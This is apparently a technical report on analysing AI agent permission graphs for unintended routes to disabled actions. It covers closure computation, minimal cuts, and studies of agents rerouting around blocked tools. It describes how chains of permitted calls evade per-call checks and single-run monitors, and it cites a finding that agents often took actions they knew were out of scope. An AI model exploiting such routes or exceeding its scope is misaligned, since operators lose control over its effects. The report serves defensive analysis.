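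In the example, the editor's right to publish belongs in the delegation graph, and the draft's possible route through the notes folder belongs in the provenance graph. The delegation graph has no path from the agent to the nightly job, because nobody delegated anything between them, and the provenance graph doesn't show that the editor may publish. Checking both graphs at each call can still miss the problem, because the agent's last call is an ordinary write to a notes folder and the publication happens hours later. An analyst looking for sneak paths therefore needs rules whose preconditions come from both graphs, and has to apply them before anything runs. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) takes a similar design-time approach to permissions that a company has spread over several agents.

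How readily should an analyst draw an edge? Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, are strict about it. Their program, KnotScryer, studies skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when it needs them. It connects an output of one skill to an input of another only under four conditions:

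- The input accepts that type of data.
- The agent can see the output.
- The agent can supply the input.
- The files of the two skills contain evidence for the agent's access at both ends.

Among 1,062 popular skills, only 1.48% of the pairs with compatible types met all the rule's conditions. One skill, for instance, writes its results to a local log that the agent never sees, so KnotScryer doesn't connect that log to anything. A simpler graph that joined every compatible pair had more than a million edges.

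But strictness also loses real routes. When Li, Fu and colleagues dropped the condition that the agent can see the output, the number of candidate chains rose from 13 to 126. About 40% of their tests on the larger set succeeded, which implies roughly 50 working chains, far more than the strict graph's 13. Perhaps the program had missed some outputs that agents could see. KnotScryer also limits the number of edges from each output, keeping the ones that lead to dangerous effects. These choices are reasonable for a marketplace with thousands of skills. A single operator has a much smaller graph and more to lose from a missing edge, so it makes more sense to include doubtful edges and remove them after a closer look.

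### Finding out what each tool can do

The graph can only be as accurate as the list of effects attached to each tool, and the analyst has to start with a complete list of tools. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) describes a scanner that starts each tool server and records the tools that server declares. If the server won't start, the scanner searches the server's source code for the lines that register tools. If that also fails, the scanner keeps the README as background but doesn't count any tools from it.

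A program can read tool names out of source code well, but not perfectly. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) reports a manual check of one such program on 100 projects, half in Python and half in JavaScript or TypeScript. The program found 94.08% of the Python tools and all of the JavaScript and TypeScript tools, with false positive rates of 7.40% and 8.04% respectively. Most of the false positives were helper functions that looked like tools.

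Working out a tool's effects is harder. Code analysis can trace what a tool does if the analyser can parse the language it is written in. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) reports results for nine deliberately vulnerable servers. An analyser that read the code without running it flagged both of the Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript ones, because it could not parse their code properly. An analyser that observed the servers in operation flagged all nine. The sample is small, but the JavaScript failure illustrates a wider risk that an analyser may produce the same blank result for a tool it cannot read as for one it has found harmless. The analyst therefore needs to record which tools the analyser could read.

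Language models can read large numbers of descriptions and summaries. The automated analysis in *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) covered 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers in 255 hours, or about 75 seconds per tool. People could check most of the model's labels in about ten seconds each, since most tools have a simple function. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) used GPT-4o to infer each tool's main function from its description, and the researchers then reviewed the categories by hand.

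A sneak search is mostly about what a tool can do besides its main job, so knowing its main function is not enough. In *My Credentials, Please* (2026), a model flagged at least one file-related capability on 787 of 4,806 servers (16.4%) that were not in the file system category. The paper treats this mismatch as a rough screening signal, not as proof of a fault, which seems right because many ordinary tools save files. In a graph, though, each of these capabilities is an edge that the server's category would not suggest.

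The same study tested a classifier that labels tools by name against 300 hand-labelled tools. Its precision was 99.5% and its recall 97.1%, with one false positive and six misses. These are good results, but a miss leaves out every route through that tool's unlabelled effect, while a false positive only takes some of the analyst's time. If misses were independent, a deployment with 20 relevant tools would have about a 44% chance of at least one missing label.

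An operator with only a few dozen tools can combine these methods by having a model propose effects, comparing them with the code or a test run, and having a person check each one. For every claim about a skill, KnotScryer records the source file, the relevant passage, the extraction method and a confidence score. This practice is worth copying because it lets a reviewer go back to the evidence.

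### Where the analogy breaks

A file that an agent opens may contain facts, requests or both, all of which reach the model as text. An edge that carries data may therefore also trigger an action elsewhere in the graph. In the example, anyone who can edit the draft can address a request to the agent. The safe way to draw this is to treat all text that an agent can read as a possible request for any action the agent can take, but this makes the graph much denser. *SkillScope* (2026) offers a partial remedy for skills by putting written instructions and code operations into the same graph, with separate nodes for the conditions that guard an action. This covers the instructions that come with a skill, but not those that arrive later in a document.

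An analyst can list what a calendar tool does, but a tool that runs code can do whatever its account and sandbox allow, and little of that appears in its description. In the study that used GPT-4o, such terminal tools made up only 5.0% of the total, but one is enough to affect a whole deployment. The analyst has to derive the tool's edges from the sandbox's limits. If those limits are loose, the tool is close to being one of the black boxes that the European space standard warned about. It connects to nearly everything, and the graph mainly shows that the operator should tighten the sandbox before searching for anything subtler.

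Tool sets also change while an agent is working. Circuit analysts drew plugs that pull out during launch as switches, and an operator can do the same for any tool that might be connected, but not for one that the agent discovers during a task. *FAVA* (2026) describes a system that uses a logic solver to check proposed actions against a permission graph. Even its formal proof that forbidden flows stay blocked applies only to a validated, finite graph with a fixed translation of the policy, so the proof doesn't carry over when a new tool changes the graph. The operator can either repeat the analysis after every change or prevent the agent from adding tools that nobody has analysed.

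The last difference is that an agent may search for other routes after a denial, whereas current only flows through paths that are already closed. The agent's own judgement is a weak safeguard. According to *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, a forum post that recounts an investigation by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood, agents often recognised that an action was out of scope but rarely stopped because of it. So, as with a human attacker, an analyst can't dismiss a route because it needs an odd combination of steps. But an agent also chooses which routes to take and may never try one that the graph contains, whereas current takes every closed path. The graph therefore shows that a route exists, but not how likely an agent is to use it.

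## Computing which disabled actions are still reachable

A reader can find all three routes to a public draft in the publishing example by checking the table of rules. A real deployment may have hundreds of facts and thousands of rules, which are too many to check by eye but easy for a computer to process. The computer starts from the known facts, applies every rule whose preconditions hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until a round adds nothing new. Logicians call the resulting set of facts the closure. If the closure contains the effect that the operator wanted to prevent, the model contains at least one route to it.

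```
known  = the starting facts
record = an empty list

repeat
    new = an empty set
    for each rule that is not yet in record
        if all of the rule's preconditions are in known
            add the rule to record, with the round number
            if the rule's conclusion is not in known
                add the conclusion to new
    add everything in new to known
until new is empty

if the forbidden effect is in known, report it with record
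```

The example starts with nine facts: the seven in the list, plus the assumptions that outsiders can open a share link and that the editor complies with requests.

| Round | Facts that the rule combines | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent can read the draft and write to the notes folder | The draft is in the notes folder |
| 1 | The agent can read the draft and message the editor | The editor has the draft and a request |
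| 1 | The agent can read the draft and export files | An exported copy exists |
| 2 | The draft is in the notes folder, and the nightly job copies it | The draft is public |
| 2 | The editor has the draft and a request, may publish, and complies | The draft is public |
| 2 | An exported copy exists, the agent can link to it, and outsiders can open the link | The draft is public |
| 3 | No rule is left to apply | Nothing new, so the program stops |

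The record of applied rules is as useful as the list of disabled actions that are still reachable. A program that stopped at the first way of making the draft public would report only the notes folder, and an operator who fixed it would leave two other routes open.

The loop always ends, because every round except the last adds at least one fact and the model contains a limited number of them. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) gives the running time as O(n + mk), meaning it grows at most in proportion to n + mk, where n is the number of facts, m is the number of rules, and k is the largest number of preconditions in any rule. In the example, n + mk is 13 + 6 × 3 = 31. For a deployment with 1,000 facts and 5,000 rules of up to four preconditions each, it would be 21,000, which a laptop can handle in well under a second. To run this fast, the program has to keep a count of each rule's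 missing preconditions instead of rereading every rule in every round.

Spera's main result is that a simple form of Datalog computes exactly this kind of closure. Datalog is a decades-old language for querying databases with if-then rules, so an operator can use existing software instead of writing the loop. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which uses Datalog to approve or block an agent's tool calls as it runs, notes that evaluation on a finite set of facts always finishes and gives a single answer. It also notes that rules can refer to themselves, so a few rules can follow data through any number of steps.

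Separate reviews can miss a route because rules can have several preconditions. In a companion paper, *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026), Spera proves that two agents can reach a forbidden effect together even if neither could alone. In the example, the agent's access to the draft, the notes folder and the editor is harmless if nothing gets published from those places, and the nightly job and the editor's permission are harmless if the agent can't supply the draft. Someone who reviewed each group separately would approve both, but together they contain two routes.

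Spera, of the company Minerva CQ, also reports that 42.6% of 900 multi-tool runs involved joint preconditions. He attributes this figure to two public collections of tool-use tasks in one paper but presents it as a result from a telecoms deployment in the other, so it is only a rough guide to how common steps with joint preconditions are.

### The nine minimal cuts

Each route in the example depends on three of the seven facts:

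- **Notes folder:** the agent can read the draft (R) and write to the folder (W), and the nightly job copies the folder (J).
- **Editor:** the agent can read the draft (R) and message the editor (M), and the editor may publish (P).
- **Share link:** the agent can read the draft (R), export files (E) and create links (L).

With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the draft can become public if

R ∧ [(W ∧ J) ∨ (M ∧ P) ∨ (E ∧ L)]

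A cut is a set of permissions or connections whose removal makes this expression false. Removing R is enough, because all three routes need it. If R stays, the operator has to break every pair by removing W or J, M or P, and E or L. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 more cuts, for a total of nine. All nine are minimal, meaning that restoring any removed item would reopen a route.

The smallest cut is a poor choice because it stops the agent from reading the draft, so the agent can't help write it. The other eight cuts each remove three things, but they disrupt different work. Removing M stops this agent from asking the editor for anything, including an ordinary review. Removing P means a person has to publish every article the editor handles, whoever wrote it. A program can rank the cuts only if the operator first rates how disruptive it would be to lose each permission.

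The operator could also change the share-link setting so that only colleagues can open links. This gives the share-link route a third place where it can be cut and raises the total to 13 minimal cuts (1 + 2 × 2 × 3). The editor's refusal should not count as another option. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which works out minimal cuts for a hidden compromise that spreads between agents, warns that a permission list the model merely interprets does not establish that a control holds. An instruction asking the editor not to publish unapproved drafts has this weakness, but a publish tool that rejects any draft a person hasn't approved works whatever the editor decides.

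After making a cut, the operator should keep a list of the rules that now lack only one precondition. Spera calls these rules the boundary. If the cut removed permissions J, P and L, anyone who restores one of them, perhaps months later and for an unrelated reason, lets the agent make the draft public again.

### Assuming that permissions are never lost

The program only adds facts, but a step in a real deployment can also take something away. A token may expire, or a session may close. The program ignores these losses and treats every permission as available at the same time, an assumption security researchers call monotonicity.

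A negative answer is trustworthy because the program keeps every conclusion it reaches. If some sequence of steps would make the draft public, the preconditions of its first step are among the starting facts, so the program applies the same rule and adds the same conclusion. Each later step depends only on starting facts and earlier conclusions, all of which the program has kept, so it applies those rules too. The last step adds the forbidden effect to the closure. If the effect is missing from the closure, no route exists in the model, although one may still exist through something the analyst forgot to include. In Miller's terms, the closure is the safe but pessimistic bound TA.

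This argument fails if a rule requires something to be absent. Suppose the website publishes submitted drafts automatically whenever no reviewer is on duty. A program that keeps every fact would stop applying this rule once it added the fact that a reviewer is on duty, so it could miss a route that works when no reviewer is. The analyst can restore the guarantee by dropping the condition and assuming that the site may publish submitted drafts at any time.

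A positive answer is less certain. Suppose exporting a file always ends the session in which the agent may create share links. The program still reports the share-link route because both of the route's rules are correct, but no agent could follow it, since the export removes a permission that the next step needs. This is the same kind of false alarm as a current path that needs one switch to be in two positions at once.

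Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik (2002), in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*, make the same assumption about attacks on computer networks and base their defense of it on experience. Their laboratory had spent more than a year encoding attack steps from penetration testers' training sessions without finding one for which the assumption was implausible. In one case, two steps compete for the same network port, but they argue that an attacker can often switch the port back and forth between them. They admit that their experience "is hardly a guarantee". *Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis* objects that monotonic models cannot represent some real situations. This limitation matters less to a defender who wants to rule routes out, because ignoring a loss can add a false route to the results but can't hide a real one.

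*FAVA* relies on a similar property while an agent is running. New information about where data came from can create a conflict with the policy but cannot resolve an existing one.

### Confirming a candidate route

A route in the closure is only a candidate until someone shows that it works. Trying it in the live deployment could publish a real draft, so the test needs an isolated copy in which the effects are simulated. There seems to be no published procedure for doing this with permission graphs, but a reasonable one would have five steps:

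1. Copy the tool list, permission rules, subagents and schedules into an environment that has no connection to the real services and no working credentials.
2. Replace each outside service with a stand-in that accepts the same requests, applies the same settings and records what it would have done.
3. Replace the draft with a dummy document that contains a unique string.
4. Carry out the steps of the route in order, using direct tool calls where possible, and trigger any scheduled jobs.
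5. Search the stand-ins' records for the string.

If the string appears on the simulated public site, the route works in the copy. If a step fails, the tester needs to find out why. If a permission check blocked the call, the analyst may have left a real control out of the graph. But if the export tool failed because the dummy document was too long, the route is still open for shorter documents.

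A step that depends on a model's choice needs repeated trials. If the editor refuses 100 independent requests in a row, its true compliance rate could still be about 3%, since an editor with that rate would refuse all 100 in roughly one test out of 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). Differently worded requests might also succeed more often. The analyst should therefore leave the route in the graph, perhaps with a lower priority.

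The copy can also differ from the live system. If the simulated file service blocks outsiders while the real one lets them in, the tester will wrongly rule out a route that exists. The tester should copy the settings from the live service, much as NASA told its analysts to check candidate paths against the equipment as built.

The nearest published work is *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025), which models two multi-agent applications, a trip planner and an automatic email responder. The researchers carried out multi-step attacks on testbed versions of the applications. They were looking for ways to exploit vulnerabilities, but the same setup would work for routes that don't rely on one.

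### What is possible to decide

The closure is fast to compute because the model never removes a fact and its set of possible facts is fixed in advance. Older results in computer security and planning show what happens without these restrictions.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a system's permissions as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each object, and rights such as "read" or "own" in the cells. A command checks whether certain rights are present and, if so, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys rows and columns. The table is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands could put that right in a cell that did not already contain it.

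They proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every system of this kind. The proof uses permissions to build a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each cell of the tape becomes a row in the table, and each move becomes a command. Rights record the symbol in each cell and the position of the reading head. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new row. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can predict that for every Turing machine.

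Harrison and colleagues thought this result should not "dampen the spirits" of people trying to verify real systems. It rules out a single method for all systems, but not a proof that one particular system is safe. They found that the problem becomes decidable if commands cannot create anything, though it is then PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, and it probably takes exponential time.

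Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman also showed that safety is decidable when each command performs only one operation. In *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li corrected a proof about how hard that case is. The proof had wrongly assumed that such systems are monotonic.

The general problem can be undecidable even in monotonic systems, which never remove anything. Purdue University's lecture *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* covers a 1978 paper by Harrison and Ruzzo on these systems. Safety is decidable if each command tests one condition, but undecidable if commands can test two. Every rule in the publishing example has at least two preconditions, so decidability there depends on the fixed set of facts.

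If an agent can start subagents, which can start subagents of their own, the graph can grow without limit. An operator can keep it finite by capping the number of subagents, or by drawing all subagents of one type as a single node with all of their permissions combined. The combined node may produce false alarms.

Planning research more closely matches an agent's situation after a denied call. A planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) shows that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete in general, even if each action has only two preconditions and two effects. The problem becomes easy if actions never delete anything and never require anything to be absent. Each action then keeps everything that earlier actions achieved, so a plan never needs more steps than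 there are conditions to achieve. If actions delete nothing but may require something to be absent, the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. This version is harder because achieving one condition can block an action that the plan needs later.

The table combines these results.

| | Fixed set of facts | New objects can appear |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing is ever lost** | The closure decides quickly | Undecidable in general if rules can test two conditions |
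| **Permissions can be lost** | Decidable, but PSPACE-complete | Undecidable in general |

For agents, the sensible approach is to run the closure with a fixed set of facts, ignoring losses, and then use slower analysis only on the candidates it finds.

Harrison and colleagues recommend removing trusted parties from the table before asking whether a right can leak, since otherwise the answer may be a trivial yes. In the publishing example, the analyst leaves out the person who approves drafts, who can obviously make them public. The editor subagent stays in because nobody can guarantee that it will refuse. Harrison and colleagues also count a right as leaked even if the same command deletes it immediately, because data may have moved in the meantime. Publication is similar, since taking down a web page does not retrieve the copies people have made.

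Some systems remain easy to analyse even when programs can create new objects without limit. One is the take-grant model. In 1977, Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder published a test that decides whether a program in this model could ever obtain a given right, in time proportional to the size of the graph. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) explains the model's rules. A program with a "take" right over another node can copy the rights that node holds, and a program with a "grant" right can give the node copies of the program's own rights. Programs can also create new nodes and remove rights.

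The test is fast partly because two cooperating programs joined by a take or grant connection can pass rights both ways along it, whichever way it points. A group of programs joined like this can share every right that any of them holds. If one agent can hand credentials to another, it is safest to treat the two as a single agent with their combined permissions.

Snyder also considers how many parties must act before a right can spread, which suggests ranking routes by that number. The agent can use the notes-folder and share-link routes alone, because the nightly job runs anyway. The editor route requires a second agent to cooperate, so it is probably less urgent.

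Rights and information can follow different paths. Bishop (1988), in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, explains the rules he and Snyder devised for information. If one program can write to a file and another can read it, information can pass between them even though neither can give the other any rights. A program can also pass information along by reading from one place and writing to another. Testing whether information could get from one node to another also takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

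In one of Bishop's examples, a program can never obtain the right to read a certain file but can still learn its contents. The notes-folder route also moves text without giving the agent any new rights, so the closure needs rules for information as well as for rights.

### Network attack graphs

Network security researchers have used this kind of search for more than twenty years. An attack graph shows how an intruder could combine weaknesses on several machines, with each step providing the access needed for the next. Security teams used to draw these graphs by hand. Sheyner and colleagues (2002) considered this impractical for graphs with more than a hundred nodes. In *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs*, they instead generated the graphs with a model checker, a program that explores the states a system can be in. Each state is a complete description of the system at one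 moment.

This approach did not scale well. Ammann and colleagues cite a test with only five machines and eight kinds of attack step, which took two hours and produced 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. Each state in that test consisted of 229 yes-or-no conditions, which have 2²²⁹, or about 10⁶⁹, possible combinations. Ammann and colleagues instead gave each condition its own node, so their graph needs at most 229 nodes for the same problem.

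Their algorithm essentially computes the closure and labels each attack step with the number of its round. In the worst case, its running time grows in proportion to A²E, where A is the number of conditions and E is the number of attack steps. E grows quickly with the number of machines, because a step that involves two machines needs a separate version for every pair.

*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) describes a program that performs this analysis in Datalog. Once the program has the necessary information, it can analyse a network with thousands of machines in seconds. It could reason about 84% of the Red Hat Linux bugs reported in OVAL, a formal language for describing vulnerabilities. On a real network with hundreds of users, it found a violation of the security policy, and the administrators took steps to fix it. This shows that the method can find real problems outside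 a laboratory, though one violation is little evidence of how many the program missed.

MulVAL could read bug reports in a standard format, but operators have no comparable source of facts about agents. So when Gandhi and colleagues extended MulVAL to agents, they had to start their own database of language-model vulnerabilities. They also added facts about which agents receive outside input, what tools they have, and whether they communicate directly or through shared memory. Their case studies show that MulVAL can represent agents, but two small applications are not enough to tell how well it would work on a large deployment.

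An operator looking for sneak paths could reuse this engine and many of these facts, but not all the rules. An attack graph normally includes a vulnerability, whereas every part of the publishing example works as designed. Wang and colleagues' query is closer to what the operator needs. It searches an agent program's dependency graph for cases where a prompt can influence an agent, the agent can call a sensitive tool, and the influenced text may enter the tool's inputs. It follows data through any number of agents, but covers only influence that starts with a prompt.

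### Why routes are hard to list and cuts are hard to minimise

The closure can show that a route exists without listing every route. Suppose an effect requires ten steps in a fixed order and the agent has three different tools for each step, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes. The closure needs only 30 rules, three for each step, and reaches the effect in ten rounds. With 20 steps, there are nearly 3.5 billion routes but only 60 rules.

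An operator seldom needs the full list. A program can find one route by tracing backwards through the record. Ammann and colleagues give a fairly efficient way to find a route with no unnecessary steps, but finding the one with the fewest steps is NP-complete. Bylander showed that the shortest plan is similarly hard to find in planning, even without deletions, because one step may help with several goals.

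An analyst can quickly check whether a set of permissions is a minimal route by running the closure on the whole set, then once for each permission with that permission left out. The set is minimal if the effect is reachable in the first run and in none of the others. For the three permissions in the notes-folder route, this takes four runs. Spera states that this problem is coNP-complete, which would make it computationally hard, but his own definitions imply the quick check described here.

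The number of minimal cuts can differ greatly from the number of routes. In the ten-step example, removing the three tools for any one step blocks all 59,049 routes, so there are only ten minimal cuts if no tool serves two steps. The publishing example has three routes but nine minimal cuts. Ten separate routes that each needed two removable permissions would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal cuts.

Finding the smallest cut is also hard. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) proves that choosing the smallest set of security measures is equivalent to the minimum hitting set problem. The task in that problem is to choose the fewest items that include at least one from each set in a collection. In a permission graph, each route is a set and its permissions are the items. The problem is hard because routes overlap. One permission may serve dozens of routes, and whether it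 is the best one to remove depends on which others the operator removes.

*Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs* (Sheyner and Wing, 2004) therefore uses standard approximation methods. A greedy program, for instance, repeatedly removes the permission that appears in the most unblocked routes. In the publishing example, it would first remove the agent's access to the draft. That is the smallest cut, but it makes the agent useless, so the program should divide the number of routes each removal blocks by how much the removal reduces the agent's usefulness.

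If there are too many routes to list, the program can alternate between finding routes and choosing cuts. It runs the closure, extracts one route, and finds the lowest-weight cut that blocks every route extracted so far. It then runs the closure again with the permissions in that cut removed. If the effect is still reachable, the program extracts another route and chooses a new cut. When the effect becomes unreachable, the cut blocks every route in the model, including those the program never extracted. No cut with a lower weight would work, because it would leave at least one extracted route open. Finding the lowest-weight cut in each round is a hard problem in the worst case, but a modern solver should usually manage it for an operator with a few dozen removable permissions.

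## Routes through chains of permitted tools

The closure can only combine rules that an analyst has written down, so it helps to know where unintended routes tend to come from. Some use only the agent's permitted tools. These routes arise through substitution, where another tool has the same effect as the disabled one, or through composition, where several calls that the operator would allow individually together produce a forbidden effect.

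If the operator in the publishing example had left the agent a tool for editing the website's files, the agent could have used it to make the draft public in a single call. That tool would be a substitute for the publish tool. The share-link route is a composition. Exporting a file doesn't publish it, and a public link to a harmless file is harmless, but together the two steps make the draft public.

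A check on a single call can stop a substitute if the rule covers that tool, because the call causes the whole effect. A check that stops the share link must also account for what an earlier call put in the file.

### What agents keep when editing tools go

Coding agents have many overlapping tools. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) points out that most of Claude Code's file tools duplicate ordinary shell commands. The exception is its editing tool, which replaces an exact piece of text in one step, something that is awkward to do in a shell.

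Their study was about cost, but it also works as a test of whether one tool can substitute for others. They ran Claude Code and Codex with three sets of tools: the full default set, a shell with tools for reading and searching, and a single tool that runs Python and shell code. With each set, the agents attempted 93 self-contained computation tasks and 100 tasks that required changes to real software repositories, three times each. The table compares the single code-running tool with the cheaper of the other two sets, which was the shell set for computation and the full set for repositories.

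| Tasks | Agent | Change in pass rate (points) | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | 0.0 | −24.6% |
| Computation | Codex | +2.5 | −6.7% |
| Repositories | Claude Code | −1.7 | +14.4% |
| Repositories | Codex | +0.3 | −19.9% |

None of the differences in pass rate is statistically significant, and neither are the two middle cost figures. The repository tasks matter most here, because an agent can't fix a repository without changing its files. Without its editing tools, Claude Code wrote a script for each edit and produced about 40% more output, but it solved nearly as many tasks. Removing the editing tools to protect the files would have changed the cost without making the files any safer.

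The evidence for Codex is a little weaker because Codex has no setting to block its patching tool. Claude Code blocked the removed tools outright, but Yang and colleagues could only tell the model in Codex not to use the patching tool. The model mostly complied. In one batch of runs, they counted 4 uses under the code-only restriction, compared with 344 under the full set of tools.

Removing a tool is more likely to disable an action when the tool's credential is removed too. Without a file-editing tool, code running under the agent's account can still edit any file that the account can edit. But the code can't make a payment if the payment tool holds the only credential and the code can't access it.

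### Compliant rerouting under a strict policy

A policy can also restrict every process on a machine, whichever tool started it. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, built Boundary-Bench to measure how such policies affect coding agents. It adds restrictions to Terminal-Bench 2.1, an existing set of 89 command-line tasks. Twelve agents attempted every task three times under each of three policies:

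- **Open:** the agent has administrator rights, an unrestricted network connection and a writable disk.
- **Ordinary user:** the agent loses its administrator rights.
- **Strictest:** the agent also loses any remaining means of gaining privileges, can reach only a fixed list of 205 domains, plus the service that runs its model, and can write only to its workspace and a few temporary folders.

Nobody told the agents about the restrictions. They encountered each one as an ordinary system error.

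The researchers first checked which tasks were still possible under the strictest policy. The benchmark's own solution still worked for 50 tasks. It failed for another 32, but the researchers wrote new solutions that obeyed the policy. That left seven tasks with no compliant solution. Six required writing to a protected location, and one needed a file available only from a blocked site.

The policy blocked 21 of the 30 outside domains that the benchmark's solutions relied on. This network restriction alone made only one task impossible, because approved sites offered an equivalent for everything else.

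Those equivalents are permitted alternatives, like a manual an agent consults after losing web search. The policy forbade contact with unapproved sites, and an agent that gets the same package from an approved site has obeyed it. If the operator had wanted to keep unreviewed software off the machine, installing that package would have caused the forbidden effect, but then the policy should have restricted installation and not just which sites the agent could contact.

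The agents still struggled to find compliant solutions. Under the strictest policy, success rates fell for all twelve, by 7.1 points (Grok 4.5) to 18.3 points (Claude Sonnet 5). Some of that loss was unavoidable because the policy made seven tasks impossible. On the other 82 tasks, success rates fell by 2.4 to 13.5 points.

| Outcome on the 82 solvable tasks | Open policy | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|
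| Success | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.7% |

Agents rarely gave up because of the restrictions. Most of the extra failures came from the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, where success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the 50 tasks whose original solution still worked, it fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. The average cost per task rose by 16.0% to 167.3%, depending on the agent. Davidovich and colleagues read 200 runs by one agent on two tasks and traced 97% of the cost increase to the agent building another way to do the job, such as compiling a missing program from source.

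An analyst can't assume that an agent will miss a route because it is long or tedious. But an agent that changes course after a block isn't necessarily doing anything wrong. Under the strictest policy, about a third of the runs with complete records included at least one blocked operation, so a monitor that treated every change of approach as a breach would flag a lot of ordinary work.

Like tool-scoped rules, five of the benchmark's checks were tied to one way of achieving an effect. They looked for a task's result only where an administrator would have put it. On one task, agents had achieved the intended effect with a program in their workspace, and the success rate under the strictest policy rose from zero to 80.6% once the check also accepted such a program.

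Boundary-Bench measures how much a policy hinders an agent, and Davidovich and colleagues make no claim about how much security the policy provides. The benchmark shows that substitutes are common in coding work, where several sites may offer the same package and several programs can do the same job. An agent that works with a few specialised business systems may have fewer substitutes.

### When allowed calls add up

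Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, calls harmful composition semantic privilege escalation. It occurs when an agent makes a sequence of authorised calls a₁, a₂, …, aₙ and

effect(a₁ ∘ a₂ ∘ … ∘ aₙ) exceeds the intended scope of authorisation,

even though effect(aᵢ) is authorised for every i. The symbol ∘ means that the calls happen in sequence and their effects combine. No software flaw is involved, and Chu notes that access controls that evaluate each call separately cannot detect the problem.

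Once the operator has stated the intended scope, the closure can work out the combined effect, provided that its rules are accurate.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies a broader version of the problem, called a compositional authorization failure, in which every action passes its own check but a single run or a pair of runs violates a policy that covers the whole task. The policy's five parts cover the user's intent, the purpose for which the agent may use sensitive information, the origin of the agent's data, the limits of the user's consent, and the use of delegated authority.

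A series of tool calls can be unauthorised even if each call is authorised. For example, suppose a user consents to an agent sharing at most three free slots from a calendar, and the host allows any message that offers one slot. The host would allow four such messages, which together exceed the limit. It can easily prevent this by counting the slots.

Pandey and colleagues tested this fix on a calendar task with a small open-weight model, Qwen3-30B. With no guard, the agent exceeded the user's consent in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each call with the stated purpose reduced this only to 20, a difference that could easily be chance. A guard that tracked the total disclosed reduced it to zero. That is expected, since the guard was designed to enforce this exact limit. The more useful finding is that it blocked no permitted work in the 120 control runs. Another model, Gemma-4, never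 exceeded the limit, so how often the problem occurs depends heavily on the model.

### Violations that no single run contains

The main theorem in *Local Allow, Global Deny* concerns a subtler failure, in which permitted outputs can reveal hidden information. A scheduling assistant may tell colleagues when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In two runs, the user is free at the same times, but one busy slot is an ordinary meeting in the first run and a confidential interview in the second. The assistant offers slot 10 in the first run and slot 11 in the second. Both offers are true and permitted. But if the hidden reason caused the difference, a colleague who knows the pattern can learn something about the interview from the offered slot.

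The policy forbids this dependence. For any two runs t and t′, it requires:

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

low(t) is the task and other ordinary inputs, hi(t) is the sensitive information the agent can read, and obs(t) is what the agent discloses. D picks out the sensitive information the agent may use, in this case whether each slot is free. α picks out the parts of the disclosure that matter, such as which slots the agent offers. In words, if two runs have the same ordinary inputs and the same permitted information, the parts of their disclosures that matter must be the same.

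The proof that a monitor can't enforce this policy one run at a time takes three steps:

1. Compare any run with itself. Its disclosures are identical to its own disclosures, so no run violates the policy alone.
2. A monitor that judges runs separately and never raises a false alarm may flag only runs that violate the policy alone.
3. There are no such runs, so the monitor never flags anything, including either half of a pair that does violate the policy.

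This holds however capable the monitor is and however much of the run it can see. The proof is short because the definition makes a violation a relationship between two runs, so neither run alone can contain one.

An experiment with nine language models as judges illustrates the result. When the models reviewed the two runs one action at a time, eight blocked nothing in 30 trials. The ninth blocked something in three trials, but it also blocked one of 30 harmless controls, so those blocks probably reflected general caution. When the same models saw both runs together, eight detected the violation in every trial and one detected it in 17 of 30.

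The theorem leaves several ways to deal with the problem. A monitor can compare runs, or auditors can do so later with matched test cases. The operator can also accept false alarms, for instance by having the monitor block every disclosure after the agent has read something sensitive. Or the operator can have the agent write its messages without seeing the reasons, which in the graph is a cut that removes the permission to read them. This prevents the leak entirely, but the agent may then choose worse meeting times.

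The closure gets around the theorem by accepting false alarms. If an agent can read the reasons and send messages, then under a rule for information the reasons count as able to reach the recipient, even if the agent never lets them affect its choices. False alarms are acceptable in a design review, which only needs to produce candidates for a person to examine, but they would be disruptive in a monitor that blocks calls.

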